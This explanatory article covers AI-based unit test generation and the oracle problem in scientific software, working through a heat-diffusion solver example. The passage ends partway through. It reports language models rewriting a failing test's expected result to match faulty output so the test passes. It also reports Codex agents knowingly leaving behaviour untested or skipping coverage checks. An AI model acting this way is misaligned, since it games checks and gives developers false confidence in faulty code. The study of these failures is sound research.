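# Automatic test generation with AI, and its adaptation to scientific software

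## Tests, expected results and scientific programs

Automatic test generation uses one program to write tests for another. A software test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the output. Programmers still write many tests by hand, and researchers have worked since the 1970s on tools to do it for them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the latest of these tools. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) collects 130 articles on the use of these models in testing, only four of them from before 2023.

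A language model can read a function and its documentation, choose inputs and write an expected result. The expected result is the most doubtful part, because a test with a wrong expectation can pass when it should fail. This problem is worse in scientific software, because physicists and biologists often write programs to find answers they do not yet have.

### The parts of a test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that returns true when a year is a leap year. Suppose the function receives 1900 and returns false. The oracle is then the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. In another test, the oracle might be a stated value, a second program or a person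 looking at the screen.

A unit test is a short program that runs one function or class on chosen inputs and checks the result. The check is usually an assertion, a line that states a condition and makes the test fail if the condition is false. For the leap-year function, the assertion could be `assert is_leap_year(1900) == False`. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), traces assertions to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write them and somebody else to check them.

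Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes, where a branch is one of the ways through an "if" statement. A test on 1900 runs the branch for century years but may never reach the line that deals with 2023, so it gives only partial coverage. Coverage is popular largely because it is easy to measure, but it shows only which code ran, so removing every assertion from a test suite would not change it.

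A regression test records what the code does now, so that programmers notice if its behaviour changes later. If the leap-year function omits the rule about centuries and wrongly returns true for 1900, a regression test that records "true" will pass until somebody fixes the function, and then fail. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code. A test that expects "false" for 1900 would do this, but a test that expects "true" for 2024 would pass on both versions.

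### The oracle problem

A leap-year program can be checked against known answers, but most programs come with no list of right answers. The difficulty of finding a trustworthy way to judge an output without one is called the oracle problem. According to Barr and colleagues, William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) examined programs for which an oracle is missing or impractical to use. It described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if the answer were already known. Testers can run such a program on any input, so the label "non-testable" is slightly misleading, but they cannot readily tell whether the output is right.

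In their 2015 survey, Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of a test run and returns "accept" or "reject", though it may give no verdict on some runs. They compare it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no usable oracle is both. For example, checking that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4 is complete, because the check accepts every correct output of the leap-year function. It is not sound, because it also accepts the wrong output "true" for 1900. Many practical substitutes for a known answer likewise catch some wrong outputs and let others through.

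Barr and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles and related topics, and concluded that researchers had given the automation of oracles much less attention than other parts of testing. Tools for choosing inputs had advanced a great deal, but none of those advances helped with checking outputs. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, also calls the oracle problem a major bottleneck, and says it is more pressing now that non-programmers rely on AI-written code they cannot reliably check.

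### Test generation before language models

Older generators mainly searched for test inputs. *Feedback-Directed Random Test Generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) describes the method behind Randoop, a tool for the programming language Java. Randoop picks a function call at random, fills in the arguments with values from earlier calls, and runs the resulting sequence immediately. If the sequence is legal and not redundant, Randoop uses it to build longer ones. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) presents a Java tool that instead uses an evolutionary search over whole test suites. The tool swaps tests between suites, adds or alters calls, and favours the suites that come closest to executing every branch. If a branch runs only when x equals 42 and a test supplies 10, the distance is 32, and the search tries to reduce the sum of these distances to zero.

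None of this requires knowing what the code is for. Randoop can detect a crash or a breach of a general contract, such as the rule that an object must equal itself. EvoSuite also writes assertions, but it takes the expected values from the code under test. It runs each test on the original class and on mutants, which are copies of the class that each contain one small planted fault, and keeps a small set of assertions that distinguish the mutants from the original. These assertions record the code's current behaviour. Fraser and Arcuri acknowledge that a fault already in the program is therefore found only if a developer reads the assertion and sees that it is wrong.

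Pynguin, a similar tool for Python, is good at reaching code. Lukasczyk and Fraser (2022), in *Pynguin*, report that its best search algorithm executed 68 per cent of branches on average over 118 modules. However, Pynguin treats the output of the existing code as the ground truth, so an odd answer can become the expected one. Their demonstration function takes three side lengths and returns the type of triangle. One of the generated tests supplies the lengths 4271, 4271 and −3706, and asserts that the answer is "Isosceles triangle". No triangle has a side of negative length, and a careful programmer would probably want the function to reject the input.

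The designers of these tools counted on developers to supply the missing judgement. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, checked whether developers do. In two experiments, 97 people received Java classes, each with five planted faults, and wrote tests either by hand or with EvoSuite. The tool raised coverage by up to 300 per cent but did not measurably increase the number of faults people found. Participants who used it spent most of their time studying its output. Only five of the 49 people in the first experiment worked in industry, so professionals might do better. Still, the result casts doubt on high coverage as a sign of good testing.

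In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) tried three tools, Randoop, EvoSuite and Agitar, on 357 real faults from Java projects. They generated tests from the corrected version of each program and ran them on the faulty version, exposing about half of the faults. This set-up suits regression testing, but it favours the tools because a developer with an undiscovered fault has no corrected version to start from. The search-based tool Pynguin is still in active development, and according to *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025), many newer generators, including CodaMosa, extend it with a language model that guides the search.

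### Software that people write to find the answer

*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, defines scientific software broadly as software used for scientific purposes, mainly to understand or predict real-world processes. Examples include climate models and the nuclear weapons simulations that replace field tests nobody can carry out. The programs range from about 1,000 to 100,000 lines of code, and scientists often write them themselves because the work requires so much knowledge of the subject.

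Weyuker's description fits such programs closely. Climate scientists, for example, use models to predict temperatures that nobody knows yet, such as those of 2080. A rough idea of the answer helps only somewhat, because faults in numerical code tend to change the output slightly without causing a crash. Kanewala and Bieman cite small mistakes that made seismic programs less precise, and papers that scientists had to retract. In one comparison they report, several programs for geoscientists gave results that all looked reasonable but were essentially different. Newer fields have the same problem. *BioTester*, a 2026 article on testing bioinformatics software, attributes it to complex statistical models, which make the expected output hard to specify even where the results may inform tumour screening or the diagnosis of newborns.

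The review also mentions scientists who thought they had to change the physics in their model or develop a new algorithm, and later found that the problem was a small fault in the code. Engineers try to distinguish verification, which checks whether the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those equations describe the world. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, adopts the phrases "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations" for the two, and considers them as distinct as mathematics and physics. His example is a program for incompressible flow, which assumes that the density of the air stays fixed. If someone applies it to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound, the results will disagree with experiment even though the program is not at fault.

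Roache holds that verification needs no laboratory experiments and should be complete before anyone compares the program's output with measurements. This order makes sense because a disagreement between an unverified program and a measurement could come from either the physics or the code.

Unit tests mostly serve verification. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes their purpose as checking that the basic building blocks of a program carry out their intended algorithms, so that tests of larger parts can build on them. A scientist who runs a verified program on a new problem still has to estimate the numerical error of that run, because a grid that was fine enough for the old problem may be too coarse for the new one.

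### A small solver for heat diffusion

A solver for the spread of heat in one dimension is simple enough to check by hand and already raises most of these difficulties. Picture a thin metal ring that is warm in one place. Physicists describe what happens next with the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², in which u is the temperature, t the time, x the position along the ring, and D a constant that is larger for materials in which heat spreads faster. A computer cannot store the temperature at every point. The program therefore cuts the ring into cells of width dx, numbers them, and moves forward in time steps of length dt. At each step it computes a new temperature for every cell i:

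new u[i] = u[i] + r(u[i+1] − 2u[i] + u[i−1]), with r = D dt / dx²

The bracket compares a cell with its two neighbours. If they are warmer than the cell on average, the bracket is positive and the cell warms up. The number r sets how strongly the cell responds in one step. The grid is periodic, so the first and last cells are neighbours, as on a ring.

Suppose five cells have the temperatures [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] and r is 0.25. The middle cell becomes 1 + 0.25 × (0 − 2 + 0) = 0.5. Each cell beside it becomes 0 + 0.25 × (1 − 0 + 0) = 0.25. The two outer cells have only zeros around them and stay at 0. After one step the row is [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0], which still adds up to 1 because heat has moved between cells but none has been gained or lost.

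This makes a good unit test. The starting row and r are the input, the function that performs one step is the code under test, and the oracle is a hand calculation. If the function is a plain loop over the cells, the test executes every line of it but can still miss a fault. If the programmer forgot that the cells form a ring and used zero for each end cell's missing neighbour, the test would still pass, because the cells on either side of the join contain zeros. A second test could start with the warm spot in the first cell. From [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] the correct result is [0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25], but the faulty function returns 0 in the last cell. Only the second test is fault-revealing, although both have full coverage. The National Research Council urges care with coverage in scientific code for this reason, since the metrics tend to record that a portion of code ran, whatever the input values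 were.

The choice of r also matters, because the method is reliable only when r is at most 0.5. With r = 0.6, the original row gives −0.2 in the middle cell, which is colder than any cell on the ring at the start. The function has applied the formula correctly, but the result makes no physical sense. A tool that copies current outputs into assertions would store −0.2 as the expected value, much as Pynguin stored its impossible triangle.

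Even the sensible value of 0.5 is correct only in the sense that it is exactly what the formula gives. The formula only approximates the heat equation, whose solution differs somewhat because real time does not advance in steps. The equation also leaves out the heat that a real ring loses to the air around it. No unit test of the function will reveal that omission, which is a matter for validation. Calculating expected results by hand is also impractical for large runs, since a run with a thousand cells and a hundred thousand steps involves a hundred million cell updates.

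## How a language model builds a test suite

When a language model receives a function and a request for tests, it returns text. The text usually looks like a test, but it may call functions that do not exist or expect the wrong answer. Test generators therefore surround the model with an ordinary program that runs each test, sends any error back to the model and decides which tests to keep. In outline, the program works like this:

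```
for each function to be tested:
    messages = instructions + source code, signature, documentation,
               dependencies and existing tests
    repeat until every branch has run or the attempts run out:
        test = model(messages)
        compile and run test
        if it fails:
            add the test and its error message to messages
        else if it reaches no new code, or fails when run again:
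            discard it
        else:
            keep it
        add the branches that have not run yet to messages
remove duplicate tests
```

A function's signature is the line of code that gives its name and arguments, and its dependencies are the other parts of the project that it uses. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 studies of test generators that use language models. Not every system includes every step, but many use a compiler or a test runner to correct the model's first attempt.

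### How the loop developed

TestPilot, which Schäfer, Nadi and colleagues presented in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Unit Test Generation* (2023), writes tests for JavaScript. JavaScript functions do not declare their input types, so older tools have trouble constructing valid calls. TestPilot's prompt contains the function's signature and, optionally, its body, its documentation and examples of its use. In trials on 25 JavaScript packages, high coverage depended on all five components of the prompt. TestPilot also ran its tests and used the failures to repair them, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-Based Test Generation*.

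In *ChatUniTest*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general cycle of generation, validation and repair for Java, and added a method for choosing which parts of the project go into the prompt. Their tool beat EvoSuite, the evolutionary search tool, in half of the projects they tried and had the highest line coverage overall.

A test that runs may still cover no new code. *CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) addressed this for Python by measuring coverage after every run. It saves a test if the test passes and increases coverage. Otherwise, it continues the conversation with the model, points out the problem and asks for an improvement.

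### What goes wrong at each step

In two evaluations that Chu and colleagues cite, the most common compilation error is a name the compiler cannot find, because the model has invented a function or used a real one without importing it. In an early experiment on Java projects, the model was shown none of the project's other classes, and 42 per cent of the generated tests did not build. Newer generators look up the missing definitions with the same software that code editors use to suggest completions. More context does not always help. In one benchmark, 30 per cent of CodeLlama's tests compiled when it was given a bare outline of the class, but only 23 per cent did when it was given the full code.

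Errors in a test's set-up are subtler. *KTester* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that had to store a value under a label defined elsewhere in the project. The model wrongly guessed that the label was "dagName", so the branch that looks for the real label never ran. A good remedy is to show the model how the rest of the project calls the function, because those calls contain the correct set-up. The wording of the request also matters. ChatTester, the tool presented in *No More Manual Tests?* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2023), asks the model to describe what the function is meant to do before writing the test, which led to more correct assertions.

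When a test fails, the generator can repair it with fixed rules or with another request to the model. Rules are enough for simple faults such as a missing import, and CoverUp can install a missing module by itself. TestART, a Java generator, tries such rules first and calls the model only if they fail. According to Chu and colleagues, 79 per cent of TestART's tests passed on a set of real projects, against 60 per cent for ChatUniTest. ChatTester took about 15 seconds to write the first version of a test and about 30 more for each round of repair.

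Some tests run without error but check almost nothing. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a test replaces an entry in a table and should get the old entry, "Value1", back, but it asserts only that something came back. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a sorting function, `doSort`, that never calls it directly. The test calls a different function that uses `doSort` internally, so the coverage tool still counts the lines as covered. The paper suggests measuring how many tests call their target directly.

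*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) applies a more direct check to tests written by three coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. The researchers replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing, then ran the tests again. A test that still passed was not checking the function's behaviour. Between 8 and 14 per cent of the agents' tests passed on the stubs, as did 11 per cent of those written by people. A generator could use the same check to discard such tests.

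The last steps filter the tests. Models sometimes write a placeholder test and later a complete one with the same name, so Li and colleagues' tool keeps the longer of the two. Developers soon stop trusting unstable tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next, so TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta, keeps a new test only if it builds, passes repeatedly and increases coverage. Repeated runs are a less reliable filter for scientific software, because a simulation that draws random numbers can vary between runs even when the code and the test are both correct.

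### The loop on the heat solver

Suppose `heat.py` contains a correct version of the heat-diffusion solver, divided into two functions. The first, `step`, advances the ring by one time step. The second, `run`, computes r, stops with an error if r is above 0.5, and otherwise calls `step` repeatedly.

```python
def step(u, r):
    n = len(u)
    return [u[i] + r*(u[(i+1) % n] - 2*u[i] + u[i-1]) for i in range(n)]

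def run(u, D, dx, dt, steps):
    r = D * dt / dx**2
    if r > 0.5:
        raise ValueError("time step too large")
    for _ in range(steps):
        u = step(u, r)
    return u
```

The expression `% n` wraps the index from the last cell back to the first, and Python treats index −1 as the last cell, so the ring closes in both directions.

Imagine that the generator's first prompt contains the source of `step` and a sentence of documentation saying that the file can also advance the ring from given values of D, dx and dt. The model has not seen `run`, so it guesses a name:

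```python
from heat import solve

def test_one_step():
    result = solve([0, 0, 1, 0, 0], D=1.0, dx=1.0, dt=0.25, steps=1)
    assert result == [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0]
```

Python stops at the first line with `ImportError: cannot import name 'solve' from 'heat'`. The generator sends the model this message and the signatures of the functions that `heat.py` does contain, and the model replaces `solve` with `run`. The test now passes, because r is 0.25 and the expected row matches the hand calculation. Nine of the ten lines of code have run, all except the one that raises an error, so coverage is 90 per cent.

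The generator then points out that line, and the model adds a second test to the same file:

```python
def test_large_time_step():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        run([0, 0, 1, 0, 0], D=1.0, dx=1.0, dt=0.6, steps=1)
```

This test passes only if the call raises the stated error. On its first run it ends with `NameError: name 'pytest' is not defined`, because the model did not import the testing library. A fixed rule can add `import pytest` without another request to the model. All ten lines and both branches of the "if" statement have now run.

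The loop stops here, with two sensible tests and full coverage. Neither test would catch the earlier fault at the join of the ring, but the generator does not request a third test that would, because the stopping rule is based on coverage.

### Adding knowledge, and handing over the loop

KTester, a tool built by Li and colleagues, is designed to supply what a developer on the project would already know. Before writing any tests, it analyses the whole project once and stores its classes, signatures and comments. It also finds places where the project calls each function and removes code unrelated to the call, which leaves short examples of realistic use.

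The tool then separates deciding what to test from writing the tests. The model first writes a skeleton with shared set-up and clean-up code. Next, given only the function itself, it lists scenarios in plain language, prompted from three angles: the branches in the code, the function's intended behaviour, and the errors it should raise. The model is given the project knowledge again when it turns each group of scenarios into a test. Finally, the tool merges the tests into one file and repairs them in up to five rounds.

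Li and colleagues compared KTester with other generators on 110 complicated functions from ten Java projects, using the small model GPT-4o mini. The strongest competitor, HITS, cuts a long function into slices and requests tests for each. KTester's tests passed 77 per cent of the time and covered 61 per cent of lines, compared with 71 and 52 per cent for HITS. KTester took about two and a half minutes per function, a quarter of HITS's time, and produced half as many tests. When the researchers removed the planning stage and had the model write tests directly, the pass rate fell to 53 per cent and line coverage to 48 per cent. Removing the usage examples lowered both figures less.

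Fifteen graduate students also rated tests for ten of the functions, and in over 90 per cent of their answers they agreed at least somewhat that KTester's tests were readable. Their opinions are weaker evidence that the tests are correct, since nobody checked them against known faults. The gains may be smaller with a stronger model that can search the project on its own.

Subject knowledge also matters when only special inputs reach the interesting code. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026) presents LLMSuite, a tool for testing libraries that process human language. One function in these libraries runs its main code only on phrasal verbs in a particular format, such as "gave_up", which EvoSuite is unlikely to produce by chance. LLMSuite lets EvoSuite search until it has made no progress for 20 rounds,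 then has a model write new tests and adds them to the search. On 100 classes, it covered roughly 15 per cent more than EvoSuite alone, and it also outperformed the model alone. Scientific programs probably pose a similar problem, because many of their inputs must be physically consistent before any useful code runs.

With coding agents, the model controls the loop, deciding which files to read, when to run the tests and whether to measure coverage. TestForge, an early example that Chu and colleagues describe, gained little coverage after about ten rounds. This freedom also means that an agent can skip useful steps. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs of the agent Codex on 225 projects, and in 56 per cent of the runs they found no sign that it had tried to measure coverage. It had run and repaired its tests until they passed, without checking which code they missed. In 15 per cent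 it skipped relevant source files or knowingly left out behaviour it should have tested. A prompt that warned about these failures improved most measures in a trial on 41 projects.

### Results on realistic projects

Scores from a few years ago give a poor idea of what current systems can do. On TestGenEval, a benchmark built from real Python projects, the best model was GPT-4o. According to *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), the model's tests covered 35.2 per cent of lines and had a mutation score of 18.8 per cent. The mutation score is the share of mutants, copies of the code with one planted fault, that the tests detect.

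Pasternak and colleagues' study, from November 2026, replaces that picture. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and had three agents write new ones without access to the internet. They also renamed functions and variables, so that the agents could not so easily reproduce tests from their training data. The averages were as follows:

| Who wrote the tests | Lines covered | Mutation score | Tests that pass on stubs | Lines covered per test |
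|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% | 2.2 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% | 3.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% | 11.6 |
| Human developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% | 8.5 |

All three agents beat the human suites on coverage and mutation score, though two used many tests that each covered little. The human suites came from open-source projects, and large companies may have better ones. The agents' lead was smaller in larger projects. Codex's tests detected 84 per cent of mutants in projects of up to 1,000 lines, compared with 67 per cent for the human tests, but the two were about level in projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines. The study included no larger projects, and some scientific programs are many times that size.

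Models do much worse when they work from a prompt to write tests in less common programming languages. Le Quang and colleagues tried 14 models on 3,642 functions in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby, and ran the tests inside the original projects. No model had a pass rate above 27 per cent in any language. In Julia, which is popular for scientific computing, the best rate was 20 per cent. The main obstacle was that the models invented functions. These models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are older than those in the agent study, so comparing the two studies does not show how much the agents benefited from being able to run code.

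*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task by withholding the code. It gave six agents only a detailed written specification for each of 165 command-line applications. Each mutant breaks one stated requirement, and most are so specific that exactly one test in the reference suite detects the mutant. Claude Opus 5 detected the most mutants, 55.5 per cent, at about $10.56 per application. GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1 per cent for $2.18, and the other four agents each detected less than 40 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which detected 72 per cent of the simpler mutants in Pasternak and colleagues' study, detected 38 per cent here.

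The tests missed faults mostly because they left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification says that a search command accepts several files, and the corresponding mutant ignores the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault. Uncertainty about the right answers does not explain these scores. Of Opus 5's tests, 96 per cent passed on the correct program. When the researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol run that program to look up expected results, its mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 per cent.

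The specifications in this benchmark are also far more detailed than ordinary documentation. On 30 applications, replacing the specifications with the developers' own documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score from 25.5 to 4.0 per cent. An agent is therefore unlikely to work out a research program's requirements from brief notes.

### Why generators keep only passing tests

CoverUp and TestGen-LLM both discard any test that still fails after repair. This rule is easy to automate because it doesn't depend on what the code is for. Developers can also add the resulting suite to a project at once, with no failures to investigate. The rule is right for regression tests, since their purpose is to record what the program does now.

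Reading through failing tests to find the ones that expose a fault can be a great deal of work. In one comparison on real Java faults that Chu and colleagues discuss, the best model exposed 8 of 163 faults, and roughly 135 tests failed for every one that exposed a fault. That model was small and is now old, and the high share of valid tests in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark suggests that current agents raise far fewer false alarms.

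The rule also depends on having a working program to run. Liang and colleagues point out that a generator working from requirements may have to write tests before the program exists, in which case passing cannot be the criterion. If the program exists but contains a fault, the rule may discard a correct test because it fails.

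## Where the expected result comes from, and why generated tests accept faulty code

When a test fails, the program and the expected result disagree, and somebody has to decide which is wrong. That decision depends on where the expected result came from. The row in `assert result == [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0]` could come from a hand calculation, the program's own output or a similar exercise in a language model's training data, and the assertion would look the same. If somebody copied the row from the program's output, the test cannot show that the program was already wrong at the time.

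### Seven sources of authority

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and sorted the oracles by "source of authority", their term for what a tester would point to when defending a verdict. They distinguish seven kinds, and the table shows how many studies rely mainly on each.

| Source of authority | Studies | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
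| A specification, such as documentation or a formula | 35 | Output that contradicts the description | Mistakes in the description, and behaviour it leaves out |
| The current code and its existing tests | 17 | Changes that somebody makes later | Faults already in the code |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Output that conflicts with what the model learned in training | Anything the model has learned wrongly or not at all |
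| A person's criteria or judgement | 7 | Output that a knowledgeable reader finds wrong | Errors too small or unfamiliar for that reader to notice |
| A reference program | 5 | Disagreement between two programs | Faults that both programs share |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | Changes since that version | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Implicit signs, such as crashes | 0 | Crashes and malformed output | Wrong output that looks normal |

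The specifications are mostly informal. Of the 35 studies in the first row, 23 use ordinary prose such as comments, requirements and documentation. The last row is empty because the review includes only oracles that a language model supplies or helps to determine, and detecting a crash doesn't require a language model. Four studies do use signs such as crashes as a supplement.

A reference program is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the code under test. The strongest reference is a program that someone else developed separately. Some recent tools instead have a language model write several versions of the program and use the answer that the versions agree on. This is the weakest kind of reference, because one model may repeat the same mistake in every version.

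Of the 83 studies, 42 reach their verdicts without a specification. Their methods therefore work on ordinary software, which rarely has one, but they give a developer less to support a disputed verdict. Mughal and Bilal are especially wary of oracles that rest only on the model's own knowledge, since these can be wrong without any sign of it. Their argument concerns how well a tester could defend a verdict, and they did not measure error rates. They also accept that a well-tested reference program can be a better guide than a defective specification.

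In 16 of the studies, a language model gives the verdict itself, which many papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The term covers both models that compare the output with a specification and models that merely go by what seems right, so it is little guide to how far to trust the verdict. Only one of the 83 studies concerns scientific or numerical software. It uses a specification to state how the results of related runs should compare, and leaves the verdict to a language model and human reviewers.

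### A missing exponent in the heat solver

Suppose the programmer who wrote `run`, the function that advances the heat solver, divided by dx instead of dx². The line that computes r then reads:

```python
    r = D * dt / dx
```

Both of the generator's tests from the previous section set dx to 1. Since 1² is 1, the faulty line gives the right value of r, and both tests still pass with full coverage. No test with dx = 1 can detect this fault, whatever its starting row and even if its expected result is correct.

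With D = 1, dt = 0.0625 and dx = 0.5, the correct r is 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25, and one step turns [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] into [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0]. The faulty line gives r = 0.0625 / 0.5 = 0.125, and the result is [0, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125, 0]. Here are two tests of the same run:

```python
def test_copied_from_output():
    result = run([0, 0, 1, 0, 0], D=1.0, dx=0.5, dt=0.0625, steps=1)
    assert result == [0, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125, 0]

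def test_from_formula():
    result = run([0, 0, 1, 0, 0], D=1.0, dx=0.5, dt=0.0625, steps=1)
    assert result == [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0]
```

On the faulty code, the copied test passes and the test from the formula fails. Once somebody restores the exponent, the test from the formula passes and the copied test fails, wrongly suggesting that the correction broke the program.

The wrong row looks plausible because it is symmetrical, has no negative numbers and still adds up to 1. With dx = 0.5, the faulty program computes exactly what a correct one would for a material with half the D. A plot would show heat spreading smoothly but too slowly, and a scientist would have to know the right speed to notice the error. The fault also weakens the check on large time steps. With dt = 0.2 and dx = 0.5, r should be 0.8 and `run` should stop with an error, but the faulty line gives 0.4 and the run goes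 ahead.

An earlier version of the program would expose the fault only if it included the exponent, and a reference program only if its author had not made the same mistake. A language model might detect the error from its training, because many textbooks describe this method of solving the heat equation. Its training would provide much less information about a method that a research group had just invented.

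### Tests written from faulty code

When a language model writes a test, the result depends on the text in its prompt. If that text includes faulty code, the fault can end up in the test's expected result. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They collected 318 Java methods from 17 open-source projects, with both the faulty code and the developers' later correction for each method. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests from each version, and the researchers ran every test on both.

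They counted the fault-revealing tests and the "misguided" ones, which assert the faulty behaviour and so pass on the faulty code but fail on the corrected code. When the prompt contained the corrected code, 8.51 per cent of the tests were fault-revealing and 0.46 per cent were misguided. When it contained the faulty code, 2.98 per cent were fault-revealing and 3.84 per cent were misguided. Generating tests from the corrected code therefore makes them look better at finding faults than they are, as in Shamshiri and colleagues' trial of older tools.

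One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return true if they contain the same characters, whichever Java type stores them. The faulty version returned false for "abc" stored in two different types. A model prompted with this version wrote a test asserting that this comparison should return false.

More capable models may be no safer, because the models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from correct code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is plausibly because a model that follows code more accurately also reproduces its faults more accurately. Three open models were also used to calculate the probability of each finished test, given either the correct or the faulty code. Having the faulty code in the prompt made misguided tests more probable and fault-revealing tests less probable.

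Huang, Zhang and colleagues had studied the same effect in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, a paper for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE. They counted every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. Zhao and colleagues object that most such tests are valid and do not reach the fault. In their own data, about 94 per cent of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected code, so counting them all would greatly exaggerate how often models adopt a fault.

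Coding assistants often write both the program and its tests, so a misunderstanding can affect both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, reproduced this situation with five smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks. For each task, the researchers chose the hardest fault from the solutions that gave wrong answers on some, but no more than half, of the reference tests. Tests that the models then wrote in the same conversation, with the faulty solution still in it, detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with about 25 per cent for tests they wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

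Adding the description to a prompt that already contained the code helped little. Tests written from both detected about 2 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and about 13 points fewer than tests written from the description alone. According to Konstantinou and colleagues, however, Huang and colleagues found that adding the description to faulty code did improve fault detection, so the size of the benefit remains unclear.

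The tests written from the description alone detected more faults than those written from both sources, probably because their assertions were right more often. Coverage does not explain the difference, because both sets of tests executed at least 95 per cent of lines on average. The choice of inputs does not explain it either, because the tests from the description alone often triggered fewer faults, meaning that they less often made the faulty program give a different output from the correct one.

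All these rates are low partly because the researchers excluded easy faults, so the rates do not estimate how many faults a generated suite would find in an ordinary program. The models are also weaker than the agents in TestSuiteBench. Those agents' expected results were mostly right, but the agents had very detailed specifications.

In another comparison, on Java code, oracles written by language models did nearly as well as those written by people, with mutation scores of 43 and 45 per cent. This does not contradict the less favourable results, because a test can be good at detecting newly planted faults and still accept one that was there from the start. The copied solver test, for instance, would detect a mutant that replaces the first plus sign in `step` with a minus sign, even though the test's expected row is wrong.

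### How the repair loop removes good tests

The generator's repair loop can also remove the only test that finds the fault. Suppose a model does write `test_from_formula` for the faulty solver. The test fails, and the generator sends the model an error message containing the expected and actual rows. If the model may edit only the test, the easiest way to make it pass is to replace the expected row with the actual one, which turns it into `test_copied_from_output`. If the model leaves the test alone, the generator discards it for failing.

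Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". If every test must pass on the current program, none can reveal a fault the program already has. They call regression tests hardening tests and contrast them with catching tests, which fail now and so may reveal a fault. A hardening test can also pass when it should fail. Their example is a product record whose list of suppliers should start out empty. The Python test `assertTrue(not locs)` accepts an empty list but also a missing one, so it passes even if the program never creates the list.

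Tests like this give developers false confidence, so engineers at Meta review generated hardening tests before adding them to the code base. This review depends on people noticing wrong assertions, which they often failed to do in the experiments with EvoSuite.

Zhao and colleagues had models repair tests that did not run, sending them the error messages over several rounds. After three rounds with faulty code in the prompt, each model had gained an average of 18 fault-revealing tests, but also 32 misguided ones. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by repairing only tests that did not compile. They kept tests whose assertions failed, so these could still count as detecting a fault.

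### Keeping the code out of the prompt

If faulty code misleads the model, one remedy is to leave the code out of the prompt. Konstantinou and colleagues found that writing tests from the description alone can help, even when the description is not very good. On one set of introductory tasks, they replaced the descriptions with deliberately vague or incomplete ones, and the resulting tests still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in the prompt.

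Rewording the request was much less effective. The researchers kept the code in the prompt and asked models to summarise it first, to reason step by step about what it should do, or to question and correct their own tests. With each method, average fault detection was at least 13 points lower than with the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to check its own work, but they found fewer faults.

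Many programs have no task description, so Zhao and colleagues had the model write one. The model first reads the code and describes what the method is supposed to do. A new prompt then contains this description and the surrounding parts of the class, but not the code of the method itself. In a stronger variant, the model first looks for logical mistakes and missing checks, then describes a corrected method. The averages over all models were as follows:

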